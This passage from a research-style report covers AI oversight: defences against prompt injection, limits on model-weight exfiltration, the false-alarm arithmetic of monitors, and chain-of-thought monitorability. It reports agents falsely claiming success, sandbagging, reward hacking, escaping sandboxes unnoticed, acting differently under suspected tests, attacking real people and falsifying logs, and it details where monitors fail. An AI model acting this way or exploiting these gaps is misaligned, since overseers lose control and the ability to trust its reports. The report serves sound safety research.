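Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. With its policies switched on, no real attack succeeded, while 152 succeeded against an unprotected agent. But even without attacks, FIDES completed only 50% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. These results are for GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

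Later tests also found large drops in task completion. In *SPA* (2026), switching on information-flow control reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mostly because the rules forbade using untrusted data in sensitive actions. Reports disagree about CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of harmless tasks, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Different models and set-ups may explain some of the disagreement.

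These systems also take more time and money. *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task for CaMeL, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defence. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use web browsers, cost $0.37–1.42 per task, about twice as much as running the same agents unprotected.

Better designs can recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) gives a blocked agent ways to revise its plan and continue. It completed 69–77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36–45% for one configuration of FIDES. Versions without enforcement completed 90–93% of tasks, but 30–40% of attacks succeeded. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents in a group can also reduce the loss. Most of these tests concern planted instructions, so preventing leaks alone could reduce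 usefulness by a different amount.

### Capping how much can leave

Capping outgoing data does not require understanding it. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that a cap can greatly delay their theft while still letting ordinary answers through.

If a file has size S, the cap allows C of data out per day, and a thief can use a share f of that data, then stealing the file takes

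T = S / (C × f) days.

A thief who controls all outgoing traffic needs one day to steal a 1,000-gigabyte model if the cap is 1,000 gigabytes a day. A cap of 100 gigabytes a day would extend this to ten days, but a provider whose customers need 1,000 gigabytes of answers a day would have to turn most of them away. The provider could instead reduce f.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking for leaked data by rerunning some of the model's answers. The provider logs each prompt and answer with the seed that determined the model's random choices. A separate, trusted server then repeats a random sample of the runs with the same seeds. Because the seed fixes the random choices, an honest answer should match almost exactly, though small rounding differences between computers occasionally change a word. A thief can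 hide data only within that variation.

In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this reduced f to less than 0.5%. The theft in the example would then take at least 1,000 / (1,000 × 0.005) = 200 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice and may leave the thief with an outdated model. The estimate assumes that the thief can't tamper with the logs or the trusted server, predict which answers it will check, or send data out by another route. The paper's summary gives the false-positive rate as below 1%, but its main text gives 0.01%. This hundredfold difference would matter a great deal to a busy provider.

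False alarms also build up over time. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers has a 92% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 250 independent answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied a simple form of Rinberg and colleagues' test that raised an alarm at the first word it classed as dangerous. This gave false alarms in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers.

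Their own monitor combines evidence from many answers. Its score starts at 1, can rise after an answer with a suspicious mismatch and fall after one without, and triggers an alarm at 200. If the traffic is harmless and the monitor is correctly calibrated, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for calibration errors raises this limit to 1%. In tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every simulated theft by attackers without the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. It missed some slower thefts by attackers who had the seeds.

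One of the missed thefts leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, stealing the 1,000-gigabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, which fits in a few long answers. Caps and verification can therefore protect model weights far better than they can protect a password or a medical diagnosis.

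## Monitoring agents at work

An AI agent works through a task in a long series of actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. In a single run, an agent repairing a company's billing system could write insecure code, email a customer's records to the wrong person and falsely report that every test passed. Its monitor has to look for several kinds of harm at once among many ordinary actions.

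### When harm is rare

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall flags nine of the ten. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless actions, so only about one flag in 112 is correct.

If a person takes 15 minutes to review each flag, the 1,009 flags take about 252 hours, a day's work for 32 people. Eight reviewers could check 256 flags in a day, about a quarter of the total. If they chose flags at random, they would find about two of the ten harmful actions, so the whole system's recall would be about 20% instead of 90%.

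With so few reviewers, a less sensitive monitor could catch more harm. Suppose raising the threshold for a flag lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%. The monitor then raises about 100 false alarms and six true ones. The eight reviewers can check them all, so they find six harmful actions instead of two. The best threshold therefore depends on how many flags people can review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that when developers use models to monitor training, people review only part of what the models flag. A second, more accurate checker could screen the flags before people review them, as in the cascades that filter jailbreaks.

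The numbers change if the monitor judges whole runs. If a run has 1,000 actions and each harmless action has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The company couldn't stop every run that triggers an alarm without stopping most of its agents' work. Long runs also give the monitor more chances to notice a harm that takes several steps, but a monitor that doesn't understand what the agent is trying to do may miss the harm at every step.

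Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models on logs that people had labelled for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a better score). They caught about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two of the strongest models available, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the logs when given the original instructions.

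Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't good enough where someone must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. If an auditor has recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of runs that misbehave is

p = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

For example, if the auditor flags 80% of the runs that misbehave (r), 5% of those that don't (f), and 12.5% of all runs, then about 10% of runs misbehave, even though nobody knows which flags are correct. This method doesn't work for very rare harms. If one run in 100,000 is harmful, those runs raise the flagged share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and a tiny error in the estimate of f would hide that increase.

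### What a monitor can see

A monitor can read an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes before acting (its chain of thought), or both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier model to review both the actions and the reasoning of another. A developer can also add a probe that reads the agent's internal activations, like the probes used against jailbreaks.

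Actions are the most direct evidence of harm, because an agent can't delete a database without taking an action that deletes it. They reveal much less about intent, since an agent that does a task badly on purpose may take the same actions as one that made a mistake. Their reasoning may be the only way to tell them apart. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue.

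Written reasoning has to contain enough for the monitor to predict whether the agent is doing harm, but it doesn't have to be a full account of what happens inside the model. *Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways it can fall short: the text may leave out the relevant information, include it in a form that nobody can follow, or state it clearly and still have the monitor draw the wrong conclusion. A better monitor fixes the third problem and perhaps part of the second, but it can't fix the first.

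One argument for relying on written reasoning to monitor an agent is that the agent has to write out its plan when a task is too hard to do otherwise. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors sometimes failed even then. The study covered only harmless behaviours and models of up to 31 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often monitors fail when a frontier model does something dangerous.

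### OpenAI's monitorability study

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) reports the broadest set of tests so far. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on both models, the agent and the monitor. If an agent wrote a complete and honest account of its plans in French, a monitor that couldn't process French couldn't use it.

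The researchers needed cases where they knew the right answer without reading the agent's reasoning. They used three types of test.

- **Intervention tests** run a task with and without one extra piece of information, such as a patient's own guess at the diagnosis. If the agent's answers change, the monitor should find signs that the information influenced them.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few known solutions. In one, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres in a lifetime of two millionths of a second. Dividing distance by time gives a speed faster than light, so an agent with the right answer must have used relativity, and the monitor should find it doing so.
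- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks whose results reveal what the agent did. If a programming task is impossible but the agent's program passes every test, the agent must have cheated. The monitor should detect this.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its recall by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged, so guessing at random scores 0.25. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how often each agent misbehaves, which makes comparisons between agents fairer. But for the same reason, a high score is a poor guide to reviewers' workload. The monitor in the opening example would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90, although fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

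Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did poorly. Those that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Agents that wrote longer reasoning were usually easier to monitor. A developer could therefore replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would use more compute in total.

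Weak monitors also improved when they had more time to reason about a stronger agent, and improved faster if they could read the agent's reasoning. This result is more encouraging than those for checkers that see only a finished answer, for which a stronger producer's mistakes were much harder to catch. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about them also helped.

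The monitors failed most clearly on tasks in which the agent's tools were broken and it falsely reported success. A lie like this needs no planning, so the agent may not write anything about it. In the other outcome-property tests, as far as the researchers could find, the misbehaviour that the monitors seemed to miss had been mislabelled.

### Problems with the tests

The intervention tests can't identify which answers the added information changed. For example, an agent that guesses on a four-option question picks option D 25% of the time. When it gets a hint that D is right, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks D 85% of the time. The hint caused 80 of every 85 D answers, or 94%. But the two rates, 25% and 85%, show only that it caused at least 60 of every 85, or 71%. A monitor therefore gets the maximum recall score if it flags 71% of those D answers,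 whichever ones it flags.

Outside researchers who ran some of the released tests found that most questions dropped out because the hint didn't change the answer reliably enough. With three open models, on average only 3–24% of the questions remained, depending on the model and subject. The remaining questions differed between models, so two models' scores on the same test may come from different questions.

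Some of the programming tasks meant to be impossible could also be solved. The length limit was the length of a sample solution divided by a fixed number. In one task, a sample of 1,317 characters led to a limit of 96, and a model wrote a correct program in 93. This program would be scored as cheating, and a monitor that approved it would be marked wrong. Other limits were so absurd that the model treated them as typing errors and changed them, which is harder to classify.

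The critics object more broadly that only the outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, because noticing that a model used relativity is a different skill from noticing sabotage. Guan and colleagues report some correlation between results on the neutral tests and results on the misbehaviour tests for the models then available. That gives some reason to use the neutral tests as an early warning, but a developer deciding whether to rely on a monitor needs to test it directly on the harms it is supposed to catch.

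### What changed in 2026

Newer models have given reason for worry, although Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason in the trends they had measured. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning. Even a monitor with the full record did significantly worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

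*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations could erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

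The first of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. Without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a wider range of tasks. It had estimated about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and found that the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that pace, going from three minutes to 40 would take almost four years.

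*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that horizon at probably 15–40 minutes on a similar range of tasks. Its authors had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but these results suggest that a model can now do much more thinking without writing anything a monitor could read.

The second property is that models have little control over what they write. When AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models with explicit instructions to leave content out, and doesn't report how often models do this in ordinary use.

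AISI also tested monitors with access only to agents' actions. The agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the least protected version, 45% of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that needed the most complex actions.

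The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent both gets out and avoids an alarm, so part of the rise could come from agents getting better at escaping, even if the monitor detects them as well as before.

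According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves. Developers have some influence over them. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that a technical error had made rewards depend partly on the model's written reasoning in 8% of training episodes, which could make that reasoning less informative. Developers can preserve monitorability by avoiding such errors or, as the customer-support model showed, by training for it directly.

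### When a model suspects a test

In AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them that a monitor was watching.

This makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. A model might misbehave in 10% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 0.4% of runs. The example is pessimistic, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it or acting differently.

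Internal activations can help separate these cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness inside its models and had a judge decide whether they were linked to a specific choice. The judge found such a link in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so readers know that awareness affected the results but can't tell whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

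A model may also behave badly because it thinks its situation is simulated. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since an agent that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous outside a test too.

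### What a detection rate measures

AISI's Red Team found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated the test cases (*Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, 2026). A detection rate therefore depends on the test cases as well as the monitor. To interpret one, readers need to know who made the cases, with which model, and how closely they resemble what agents do in real use. The monitor could miss more than 23% of attacks in real use, because real misbehaviour may not resemble any of the test cases.

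A monitor also has to be running wherever the agents work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the claim that a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the claims that it covers everywhere agents work and that it can itself be trusted. If a monitor with 90% recall covers 60% of the agents' work, and harm is equally likely everywhere, it catches 54% of the harm.

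In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's reasoning monitor was not running at the time. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the monitor would probably have caught the activity. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

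### Logs too long to read

Investigators had to reconstruct the attack from the agents' records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels, which would take 27 years to read at one novel a day.

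The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. The agents picked out passages for people to inspect and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. People struggled to check this analysis because short extracts made little sense without context and the agents often didn't highlight the most important findings in their reports.

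METR describes three resulting weaknesses, the first of which is plain error. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other mistakes remain.

The second is bias, since GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change under an innocent description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval "from the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

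The third is possible deception. The investigators were relying on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. They found no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. If an analysis agent reports that an attacker knew it was breaking the rules, the agent can cite the passage, and a person can read it in context. Establishing that no agent hid evidence of its actions is much harder. Over 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records. All the falsifications the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out more successful tampering elsewhere.

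METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but it also says that people alone could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. People can answer some questions by checking a random sample instead of reading everything. To test whether its records were complete, METR chose 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the action that produced it. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

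A sample of 100 messages is as easy to check when the full log has ten million messages as when it has 10,000. But the sample will probably miss rare misbehaviour, so somebody still has to search the whole log for it, and the number of confirmed cases is best read as a minimum. AISI treats its monitor's counts of cheating attempts as minimums because the monitor may have missed some.
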